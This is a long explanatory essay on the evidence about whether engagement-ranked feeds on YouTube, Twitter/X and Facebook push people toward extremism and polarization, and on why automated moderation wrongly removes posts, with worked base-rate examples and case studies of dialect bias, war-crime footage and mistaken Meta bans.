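By 2018 critics were arguing that ranking by watch time had created a worse problem than clickbait. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci told Fortune (2018) that YouTube's algorithm seemed to have learned that people are drawn to videos more extreme than those they started with. In Scientific American's *YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm Has a Dark Side*, she described how a viewer might finish a tutorial on sharpening knives and next be shown a video on why feminists were ruining manhood. In Media Matters' *How YouTube facilitates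 right-wing radicalization*, Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, said this happened because extremists are better at holding attention. He said the people in charge had assumed that maximising watch time was neutral.

The charge that ranking by engagement pushed people toward extreme views depends on several separate claims. Extreme videos have to hold viewers longer than ordinary ones. The software has to learn this and recommend such videos to people who had not asked for them. Those people then have to watch the videos, and watching has to change what they think.

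YouTube disputes the first claim, reporting no evidence that "borderline" videos, its term for those that come close to breaking its rules, are more engaging on average. When it demoted tabloid-style material, watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. The company has an interest in this answer, and here too an average hides differences between users. YouTube itself says borderline videos satisfy a very small portion of viewers, and a personalised system can still recommend the videos to those viewers.

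In 2019 the company began demoting borderline videos in its recommendations. It says this cut the time Americans spent watching such videos by 70 per cent, counting only views that came from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to. A fall of that size suggests that the recommender had been supplying much of this material. The figure does not show whether viewers lost interest or found the videos some other way. The 2019 change also means that most of the good evidence concerns a system the company had already altered.

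### What the algorithm supplied and what viewers sought

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) was the first large quantitative test. The researchers sorted channels into media outlets and three increasingly extreme political communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcasters who discussed controversial subjects, the "Alt-lite" flirted with white supremacist ideas but denied holding them, and the "Alt-right" held them openly. The researchers then traced individual users through 72 million comments on 349 channels. Roughly 40 per cent of those commenting on Alt-right channels in 2018 had earlier commented only on channels in the two milder communities. The share who came from the media channels never exceeded 6 per cent.

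This is good evidence that people moved from milder to more extreme channels, but the 40 per cent is a share of the Alt-right's commenters. A much smaller share of the milder channels' commenters moved to Alt-right channels. Among users the researchers began tracking in 2017, about 12 per cent of those who had commented only on Alt-lite channels did so, and 6 per cent of those who had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web channels.

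Comments also don't show how someone found a channel. To examine the algorithm's role, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a visitor who starts at one channel and follows five recommendations at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, the visitor came across an Alt-right one in about 1 in 25 simulations when following recommended channels, but about 1 in 2,000 when following recommended videos. The researchers collected these recommendations between May and July 2019, after YouTube had announced its changes, and the simulated visitor had no viewing history on which the algorithm could base recommendations. The researchers declined to make "bold claims" about whether the algorithm steered people.

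Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, recorded both what the site offered and what people chose. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension log their visits and save the recommendations on each page. The researchers defined falling down a "rabbit hole" by four conditions and applied them in turn:

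| Condition added at each step | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

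Only 1 per cent of participants reached an extremist channel in this way. Just 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent watching extremist channels. People who had scored high on hostile sexism in a survey two years earlier spent much more time on these channels than others did. About half of all visits to alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube, through links on other sites or search engines. Most of these viewers seem to have sought these videos out.

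The subscription test is strict, though, because someone who subscribed in 2020 may have discovered the channel in 2017 through a YouTube recommendation. Chen and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound partly for this reason. Participants who subscribed to no extremist channel received about 55 per cent of all recommendations to extremist videos. This group was so large that each member received very few on average, but YouTube's audience is large enough that such recommendations could still be numerous in total.

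Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, argued that neither kind of study could isolate the recommender's effect. Finding extreme videos among the recommendations doesn't show that the recommender made anyone's viewing more extreme, because the same person might have chosen something worse unaided. They used automated accounts, or bots, to supply the missing comparison. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history, which gave YouTube the same information about each of them. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos that the person had actually watched. The other three let the site decide, taking the first video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage. The researchers gave each video a score for partisanship and calculated

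preference = score of the person's own viewing − score of the recommended viewing

A positive result means the person chose more partisan videos than the software would have supplied. The researchers used 125 histories, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels. The average result was positive under all three rules and largest for the heaviest viewers. It did not change over the 60 videos, so there was no sign of a gradual shift towards extremity. When a bot with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost vanished from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, although a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

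These results are strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that passive viewers drift into extremism by letting the next video play. But they do not compare YouTube with and without a recommender, because the real people had been using the ordinary site, with its recommendations on the page. A viewer with strong tastes can pick the one extreme video out of thirty in the sidebar, while a bot choosing at random will usually miss it. The equation's estimate of preference therefore includes choices from the recommender's own list, as well as tastes the recommender may have helped form in earlier years. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusion to the period after 2019, since nobody can recreate the earlier site.

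None of these studies measured whether the videos changed anyone's mind. Another group of researchers built a copy of YouTube's interface and varied how extreme its recommendations were in three experiments on two political issues, with over 7,000 users. They detected no short-term polarizing effect, but warned that academic experiments can only detect effects above a certain size.

Since 2019, viewers' own demand explains most viewing of extreme videos on YouTube, though the company still hosts the channels and serves their regular audiences. There is little evidence either way for 2012 to 2018, when critics began blaming ranking by engagement.

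### What Twitter's ranking added

The two influences are easier to separate on a network where people choose whom to follow, because those choices produce a feed without any prediction. This reverse-chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues used it as the baseline for an audit of Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023).

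The researchers recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each user's engagement-ranked Twitter timeline while an overlay hid them from the user. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated both sets, shuffled together, answering questions about the tweet author's emotions, their own emotions and whether they wanted to see similar tweets.

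The table shows the average difference between ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the chronological ratings were spread.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would mean that a typical ranked tweet was angrier than about 68 per cent of the chronological ones. The shift is noticeable, but the two feeds would still overlap a great deal. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 SD. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08 SD). The researchers also had the language model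 GPT-4 rate the tweets, with similar results.

The researchers had predicted most of these results in a preregistered plan, but they were wrong about anger. They expected the ranking to leave readers happier and less angry, since a platform that tests its feed by whether people come back ought to favour pleasant feelings. Readers reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions the survey covered.

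The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to the usual defence of engagement ranking, that it gives people what they want. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that users spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so their revealed preferences favoured it. When asked, though, users liked its tweets only slightly better overall than those in a chronological feed, and they liked its political tweets less. For politics, at least, the ranked feed was not simply a closer match to what users would have chosen for themselves.

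Milli and colleagues then tested a remedy, ranking tweets by whether people said they wanted to see them. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, gave each tweet 1 point for "yes, I want to see this", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and built a feed from the ten that scored highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, about half of them picked by the engagement ranking, and a larger pool might have contained civil tweets from opponents that readers were willing to see.

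The audit is strong evidence about which tweets the ranking selected in early 2023 and how people felt right after reading them. But its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and they had to consider every tweet carefully, which people don't usually do when scrolling. It also captured a single moment, so it can't show whether the feelings lasted until the next day.

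### Turning the ranking off during an election

To study lasting effects, researchers have to change people's feeds for weeks and then measure their opinions. Guess and colleagues did this with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 American election. They moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a reverse-chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the ranked one. They published the results in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*

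Users who were switched to a chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. The political content they saw changed substantially, but not always for the better, since the chronological feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not detectably change, and neither did their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. As Milli and colleagues note, Guess and colleagues measured this over two weeks to three months.

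Defenders of the platforms could reasonably cite this experiment as the best evidence available. Users were randomly assigned on the real sites during a bitter campaign, and removing the ranking made no measurable difference to what they thought.

In 2024 critics objected that during the experiment Meta had been running emergency measures around the election that changed the ranking to reduce misinformation. If so, the users who kept the ranked feed saw less misinformation than Facebook users normally did. Guess and colleagues stood by their results as a comparison with the feed Meta was operating at the time.

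Both sides have a point because they are answering different questions. Random assignment makes the researchers' comparison valid whatever was in the ranked feed, but it doesn't show how the chronological feed would have compared with the ranking Facebook used in an ordinary month. The objection most weakens the finding about untrustworthy sources, because the emergency measures could have changed that result directly. It weakens the finding on attitudes less, but leaves open whether people would have reacted to losing a worse feed.

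### Switching the algorithm on

The 2020 experiment had another limitation, which drew less attention at the time. It removed ranking from the feeds of people who had often used it for years, and they differ from people who never had a ranked feed.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and off. They didn't need the company's help because X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. They recruited American users through a polling firm in the summer of 2023 and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Of these, 4,965 completed the final survey. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some of them and off for many of the rest.

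The table shows the difference each switch made, in percentage points, compared with similar users who stayed where they were.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
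| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column are. The comparison for switching off had about 3,760 people and the one for switching on only about 1,200, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the lack of effect from switching off. Switching on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events.

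The researchers found a likely explanation in the accounts people followed. X's algorithm showed users posts from accounts they did not follow, including political activists, and showed far fewer posts from news organisations. Some users began to follow the conservative activists they saw this way. At the end of the experiment, people who had spent it on the algorithmic setting had 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched to it. Users who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so they continued to see posts from accounts it had introduced.

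This could explain the null result of 2020 even if the ranking was harmful. If Facebook's ranking had already influenced whom people followed and what they believed, removing it for three months would not undo that. The same effect also complicates every study that uses a chronological feed as its neutral baseline, because the algorithm has helped choose the accounts in that feed. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own audit.

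The explanation has not been tested on Facebook, and the X experiment also has weaknesses. People who had opted for the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than other participants. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample to allow for such differences and the asymmetry remained, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also react to it differently for reasons no survey recorded. The shift in opinion came mostly from Republicans and independents. The experiment tested X's algorithm as a whole, during one summer and under one owner, so it can't show how much of the conservative tilt came from ranking by engagement. However, posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, which suggests that popularity played a large part in selecting them.

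### Effects that reach everybody at once

All these experiments changed the feed for a few people and left everyone else's unchanged. Like Facebook's own tests of MSI, they therefore can't measure any effect that ranking has by changing what other people post.

In the earlier example, parties adapted to a feed that favoured negative posts by raising the negative share of their output from 50 to 80 per cent, and 89 per cent of what their audience saw was then negative. If an experimenter now gave some users a chronological feed, 80 per cent of the posts in it would be negative, so the measured effect of ranking would be 9 percentage points. The increase since before the ranking existed is 39 points. The experiment correctly measures the difference between the two feeds, but it does not capture the other 30 points because both groups are reading posts written for the algorithm.

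*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet et al., 2026) examines a related effect, in which one reader's behaviour alters what the next reader sees. In its model, people arrive one at a time at a ranked list of news items, click on one, and may then "highlight" it, which stands for liking or sharing. A click adds 1 to the item's popularity, and a click with a highlight adds 1 + η, where η is the reward for active engagement. A second number, λ, sets the degree of personalization by reducing the weight of clicks from readers in another political group to 1 − λ of its normal value.

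Suppose, using invented figures, that moderate readers highlight 5 of every 100 items they click on and readers with extreme views highlight 15. Each click adds 1 point to an item's ranking and each highlight adds η points. If η is zero, 100 clicks from either group add 100 points. If η is 100, the model's maximum, 100 clicks by moderates add 100 + 5 × 100 = 600 points, and 100 clicks by extreme readers add 100 + 15 × 100 = 1,600. Each extreme reader then has almost three times as much influence on the ranking as a moderate reader. If λ is also at its maximum of 1, left-wing and right-wing readers see separate lists, and the most active people on each side shape the list that moderates on that side see.

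The researchers first confirmed in an experiment that readers with more extreme views highlighted more. They then ran simulations and a second experiment in which each person's clicks changed the list shown to later participants. People chose more extreme items under the engagement-driven ranking, and the gap widened between the choices of left-wing and right-wing readers. The second experiment introduced personalization and the engagement reward together, so only the simulations can separate their effects. It also took place on a purpose-built site and measured what people clicked on, not what they believed. It shows that the feedback loop can work with real people, but not how strong it is on a commercial platform.

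Effects on this scale could be large, but we can't conclude that they are just because experiments miss them. For instance, users might tire of hostile posts and leave, which would limit the damage.

### Exposure, feelings, opinions and polarization

The best-supported claim is that ranking by engagement changes what people see. On Twitter, it showed users angrier and more partisan posts than their own choice of accounts would have. The direction of the change depends on the platform and on what else the company does to the feed, as the untrustworthy sources in Facebook's chronological feed show. There is little evidence that YouTube's recommendations have led ordinary viewers towards extremism since 2019.

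There is good evidence that ranking by engagement affects how people feel in the moment, though it comes mainly from one audit in which people reported their reactions tweet by tweet. Nobody has shown that these reactions lead to a lasting change in mood. In the X experiment, spending seven weeks on one feed rather than the other made no significant difference to people's life satisfaction.

The evidence that ranked feeds change political opinions is moderate and recent. One well-designed experiment found that a ranked feed modestly changed views on current political questions among people who had previously avoided it. Studies that turned ranking off did not find such an effect, but they are weaker evidence against it than they appeared to be in 2023. The experiment needs repeating elsewhere because it covered only one platform and its effects were concentrated on one side of politics.

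The case that ranking by engagement caused harm is weakest for polarization. Neither the Meta experiment nor the X experiment found that the company's own ranking affected affective polarization. But Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers shifted it by moving hostile political posts up or down in X's feed, and another in which people who gave up Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. So what people read on these sites can affect how they regard their opponents. No one has shown that ranking by engagement made a whole country more polarized, but experiments that change the feed for a few thousand people over a few weeks could not have detected such an effect.

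## Why does automated moderation remove posts it was meant to protect?

Platforms also use AI to limit harm directly, by finding and removing posts that break their rules. This software leaves up some threats and removes some posts by the people the rules are meant to protect. Cause is easier to establish here than with feeds, because the platform knows what removed a post and a person can then judge whether the removal was right. But platforms seldom publish how many permitted posts they remove, so outsiders often can't tell whether such mistakes are rare or common.

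### From a written rule to a removal

Moderation starts with a written rule. Meta's rule on hateful conduct, for instance, prohibits content that targets people with slurs, according to *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation. Applying the rule requires knowing whether a slur is aimed at somebody, because the same word may be an attack in one conversation and a joke between friends in another.

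A classifier needs examples of how people apply the rule. Violations are rare, so a random sample of posts would contain few of them, and the people who build a dataset often search for words that are common in abuse. They then label each post themselves or pay others to do it. The simplest classifiers give each word or short phrase a weight and turn the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

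Each x measures how prominent a word is in the post, each w is that word's weight, and b is a constant. Training sets the weights so that the scores fit the human labels as closely as possible. A word that occurs mainly in posts labelled abusive gets a high weight, no matter who uses it.

Using a keyword search to collect training data can mislead a moderation classifier. Suppose 10,000 posts on a platform contain the word "gay" and 100 of them are abusive. A team looking for abuse collects all 100, along with 25 harmless ones. In the team's data, 80 per cent of the posts with that word are abusive, compared with 1 per cent on the platform, so the classifier will treat the word itself as evidence of abuse. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) describes a real case in which Google's toxicity classifier, Perspective, gave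 high scores to innocuous statements like "I am a gay man" because its training examples so often used "gay" as an insult.

The platform may set one threshold for automatic removal and a lower one for human review. Removal can also lead to a penalty for the account. At Meta, a first strike usually brings only a warning, further strikes bring restrictions, and after enough strikes Meta closes the account. Strikes expire after a year. Meta can close an account immediately for a single severe violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material. Users can appeal, and if they win, Meta cancels the strike.

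### Why rare violations lead to so many mistakes

Suppose, again with invented figures, that people publish a billion posts a day and 0.1 per cent of them, or one million, break the rules. The classifier catches 90 per cent of the violations, so it correctly removes 900,000 posts. It also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 999 million, so it removes 999,000 permitted posts. These false positives outnumber its correct removals.

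In general,

share of removals that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of posts that break the rules, r is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the false-positive rate. When π is tiny, even a very small f applies to an enormous number of permitted posts.

Overall accuracy doesn't show this. The classifier in the example judges 99.89 per cent of all posts correctly, but software that removed nothing would score slightly higher, at 99.9 per cent, because it would be wrong only about the million violations.

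Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01 per cent, reduces wrongful removals to 99,900 and makes about 90 per cent of removals correct. A better classifier could achieve this without making anyone worse off, but if the company simply raises the threshold on the old one, it will also miss more violations. The last row of the table assumes that the catch rate falls to 60 per cent in that case.

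| | Violations removed | Violations missed | Permitted posts removed | Removals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 900,000 | 100,000 | 999,000 | 47% |
| Better classifier | 900,000 | 100,000 | 99,900 | 90% |
| Original classifier, higher threshold | 600,000 | 400,000 | 99,900 | 86% |

Raising the threshold spares about 900,000 permitted posts a day and leaves 300,000 more violations online. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the posts are. A missed advert for fake sunglasses does little damage, but a missed threat may come before an attack. A platform therefore has good reason to set a lower threshold for threats or child abuse than for spam, although this makes false accusations more common in the categories where they do the most harm.

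The errors need not fall evenly. Let 10 per cent of posts be in one group's dialect, and let its speakers break the rules exactly as often as everybody else. If the classifier's false-positive rate is twice as high for their posts, the day looks like this:

| | Posts in the dialect | All other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts published | 100 million | 900 million |
| Violations removed | 90,000 | 810,000 |
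| Permitted posts removed | 199,800 | 899,100 |
| Removals that are right | 31% | 47% |

The group writes 10 per cent of the posts and suffers 18 per cent of the wrongful removals.

Penalties widen the gap. Someone who publishes 1,000 permitted posts a year can expect one wrongful removal at the ordinary error rate and two at the doubled rate for dialect speakers. If every removal brings a strike, five strikes in a year close an account, mistakes occur at random and nobody appeals, the chance of wrongly losing the account is about 0.4 per cent for the ordinary user and 5.3 per cent for the dialect speaker, or 14 times as high.

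### Dialect and the people who label it

The doubled rate in the example resembles what Davidson and colleagues found in 2019. They trained a simple classifier on each of five sets of tweets that other people had labelled for abuse, then ran the classifiers on two new collections. One was mostly in African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans use and that has its own vocabulary and pronunciation. The other was mostly in Standard American English. The table gives the share of each collection that the classifiers flagged.

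| Who labelled the training tweets, and for what | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers: sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists: sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| American crowdworkers: hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| American crowdworkers: offensive language | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Researchers: harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Crowdworkers, nearly half of them in Venezuela: hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
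| The same crowdworkers: abuse | 17.8% | 8.0% |

The gaps were widest for a dataset that Davidson himself had helped build. The problem persisted with expert labellers, as the classifier trained on the activists' labels flagged tweets in African American English as sexist almost twice as often as tweets in the other collection. Only the racism label in the first dataset showed the opposite pattern, and the classifier hardly ever applied it to either collection.

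These flagging rates equal false-positive rates only if the two collections contained the same amount of real abuse. Davidson and colleagues could not check this because nobody had labelled the new tweets. As a partial control, they compared only tweets that contained the same word. Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. But among tweets containing a common sexist insult, one classifier still marked 7.4 per cent of those in African American English as hate speech, compared with 2.7 per cent of the others.

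Black speakers have largely reclaimed one racial slur and typically mean no harm by it. Yet one classifier labelled 58 per cent of African American English tweets containing the slur as hate speech, and another labelled 91 per cent. Both flagged Standard American English tweets containing it only slightly more often.

The classifiers were poor at recognising hate speech in any dialect. On held-back tweets from their own datasets, two of them agreed with the human labellers on only about a third of the tweets the classifiers marked as hateful. Those datasets contained far more abuse than Twitter did, where one estimate put each type of abuse at between 0.1 and 3 per cent of tweets. By the arithmetic above, an even smaller share of the tweets they marked as hateful on a live site would have been correctly marked.

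Some of the bias came from the searches used to collect the data, whose keywords were common in African American English and so filled the data with that dialect. Labellers also introduced bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Labellers called a tweet offensive significantly less often when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate text in the dialect as toxic, while a labeller's race made no difference to those ratings. Telling labellers which dialect they are reading may therefore reduce the bias more than hiring a more diverse group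 of labellers.

Researchers soon found that changing how classifiers were trained could partly correct the bias. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) penalised a classifier for relying on features that revealed the dialect. This substantially reduced its false positives on African American English and barely affected its ability to find hate speech, so the bias was not simply an unavoidable result of detecting abuse.

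Davidson and colleagues' classifiers counted words, whereas a modern language model can read a written rule and the conversation around a post. That should help with words whose meaning depends on who says them to whom. But the model still can't use context it isn't given, and if a company checks its decisions against labels from people who misread the dialect, the model can pass the check by misreading it too. Measuring how large the gap is today would require a test that reports errors separately for each dialect, since the 2019 figures can't show it.

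### Footage of war crimes

Sometimes the relevant context is outside the post. A militia may publish a video of a killing to win recruits, and a witness may publish the same video so that someone will investigate. A classifier that learns to recognise extremist video from the images alone will give both copies the same score.

Human Rights Watch's 2020 report *Video Unavailable* criticizes platforms for removing material faster and more often, frequently because governments demanded it, in a way that kept it from investigators. Announcing the report, Human Rights Watch (2020) called it understandable that platforms remove content that incites violence, but asked them to archive it where prosecutors could reach it.

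Such footage can be crucial to a prosecution. Alexa Koenig of the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, told BuzzFeed that video taken from Facebook was "at the very heart" of the International Criminal Court's case against Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of murder.

The Syrian Archive, a non-profit group that collects evidence of atrocities in Syria, estimated that 21 per cent of the nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos it had catalogued by June 2020, or more than 360,000, were no longer available. Almost 12 per cent of the roughly one million tweets it had logged were gone too. Human rights investigators who rechecked the social media evidence in their own published reports, most of them only a few years old, found 11 per cent of it missing.

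These figures show how much disappeared, but they are weaker evidence about the cause. Human moderators also remove videos, and some uploaders delete their own, perhaps out of fear. On the other hand, an archive can only count what it catalogued, so the figures omit any video that software deleted within minutes of upload, before an investigator had found it.

A false positive of this kind is also hard to correct, because the usual remedy is an appeal by the person who posted the video, and in a war that person may be in hiding or dead.

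### YouTube's choice in spring 2020

YouTube's software normally flagged videos for people to check. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that in an ordinary quarter, reviewers cleared millions of these flagged videos. When the pandemic sent reviewers home, far fewer were available. YouTube could remove only the videos they had time to check, which would leave more harmful videos up, or let the software remove videos unchecked, including some that reviewers would have cleared. It chose the second option "because responsibility is our top priority".

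Between April and June 2020, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, more than double the number in the previous quarter. Software first detected 95 per cent of them, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. Some of the videos removed were innocent dares and challenges.

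Appeals against YouTube's video removals rose from 165,941 in the first quarter to 325,439 in the second, MyJoyOnline reported. YouTube reinstated 25 per cent of the appealed videos in the first quarter and 50 per cent in the second. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that YouTube restored 161,000 videos in the second quarter, about four times as many as in the first.

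YouTube pointed out that fewer than 3 per cent of removals led to an appeal, but removals that nobody appealed could also have been wrong. The 161,000 restored videos are 1.4 per cent of all removals, which is the minimum error rate if the appeals were decided correctly. If the other removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 5.7 million wrongful removals. The true number is probably well below that, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but it can't be narrowed down further from the published figures.

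Between the quarters, removals and appeals both roughly doubled, so about the same share of owners appealed, but the share of those owners who were right doubled. Unless the kind of person who appeals had changed, the software alone made considerably more mistakes than the software and reviewers together.

YouTube had warned in March that removals might rise. To soften the consequences, it put extra staff on appeals and mostly withheld strikes for videos that no human had reviewed. Withholding strikes was a valuable precaution, because in the worked example above, strikes turned a modest difference in error rates into a large difference in lost accounts. It may also have lowered the number of appeals, because an owner with no strike to remove had less reason to appeal.

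### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

When violence broke out in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, Meta's use of different systems for Arabic and Hebrew was a bigger problem than the threshold. At the Oversight Board's request, Meta commissioned a review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which reported in September 2022.

Meta had a classifier to protect people from hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. Its software therefore detected potential violations in Arabic at a much higher rate, and Meta wrongly removed more Arabic posts per user. In Hebrew it missed more of the posts it should have removed, partly because it had also lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis.

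The Arabic classifier probably also did worse on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects. The dialect is less common, and the training labels came from human reviewers who did not always understand it. BSR thought the classifier had likely learned their errors, much as the American classifiers had learned a bias against African American English. Meta may also have sent posts in Palestinian Arabic to reviewers who spoke another dialect, so a human check would not reliably have caught the mistake.

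Other errors came from people rather than machine learning. An employee of an outside contractor put #AlAqsa on a list of blocked hashtags while copying terms from a United States Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. The software followed the blocklist exactly and hid the hashtag from search results. People were using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had just entered.

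The volume of cases reached ten times its usual level on peak days, and Meta didn't have enough reviewers in either Arabic or Hebrew. Users whose posts were removed by mistake also received false strikes, which reduced how many people saw their later posts and stayed on their accounts if they did not appeal. The penalties were heaviest under the policy on dangerous organisations, which Palestinians were more likely to break because it covers Hamas, which governed Gaza. Meta's list of these organisations focused more on Muslim groups because legal terrorist designations do.

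BSR found no sign that Meta or its staff meant to harm any group, and called the result "unintentional bias". It also found errors in the opposite direction, with Meta wrongly removing some Israeli posts and leaving up some Arabic posts that praised Hamas or incited violence against Israelis. BSR relied on data from Meta, and nobody knew how many posts in each language actually broke the rules, so it could establish that errors happened and suggest why, but could not measure the error rate in either language.

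Responding to the review, Meta (2022) defended its rules on terrorism, hate speech and incitement as part of letting people express themselves "freely and safely". In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four it had completed by the time the review came out. The most relevant of these is a system, launched in November 2024, that sends Arabic posts to moderators likely to know the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors but gives no figures. It dropped a proposal to track how much hate speech attacks each protected group, citing limited resources. It also said that none of this was an admission that BSR had been right.

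Two years after the review, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* argued that Meta still removed too much content about Palestine and too little inflammatory content in Hebrew. An article summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre adds that Meta reported having a working Hebrew classifier in September 2023, but did not use it on Instagram comments after 7 October because it had too little data. If so, building the missing classifier had not closed the gap in Hebrew moderation.

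### Mistaken account bans

The recent complaints are about whole accounts. In late 2025, local American broadcasters began hearing from people who said Meta had wrongly banned them for child sexual exploitation. Boston 25 News' *‘More than devastating’* interviewed a great-grandmother who suspected that a family photograph had triggered her ban, and a restaurant owner who had posted a video of her staff with the words "love these kids". In CBS News' *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations*, a Chicago teacher said Meta had rejected his appeal within minutes.

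CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* reports that Meta restored a young woman's account for her dogs and admitted, "We got this wrong," after a television station intervened. Meta has not explained what triggered most of these bans, so users can only guess whether a photograph or a phrase was responsible.

Nobody outside Meta knows how many of the bans are mistaken. A petition against them had more than 60,000 signatures by July 2026, but a signature doesn't show that a ban was wrong. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments for its June 2026 decision, many from people who said that Meta had falsely accused them and that no human had read their appeal. These reports are too numerous and too similar to dismiss, but they come from people who chose to complain, and someone Meta had rightly banned might say the same.

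This pattern is plausible because few accounts post child abuse material, so even a very good classifier will accuse many innocent people. The offence is also so serious that platforms are inclined to set a low threshold for flagging accounts and to ban them immediately. These mistakes can hurt children too. Meta tells users that it reports such cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and an investigator testified in a New Mexico trial that false reports from Meta's AI were overwhelming the people who look for real abusers.

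Some unfair bans may occur even when the software classified the content correctly. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays a New York Times report about Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group and lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. If the hackers posted the material, the classifier labeled it correctly, and the injustice was that Meta punished the victim of the hack and gave her no way to explain.

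Appeals are supposed to correct mistaken removals, and in March 2026 Meta said it would let AI handle more appeals. An appeal is most useful when the second reviewer makes different mistakes from the first. The same model, or another trained on the same labels, is likely to repeat the error. In spring 2020, when YouTube had put extra resources into reviewing appeals, half of them succeeded.

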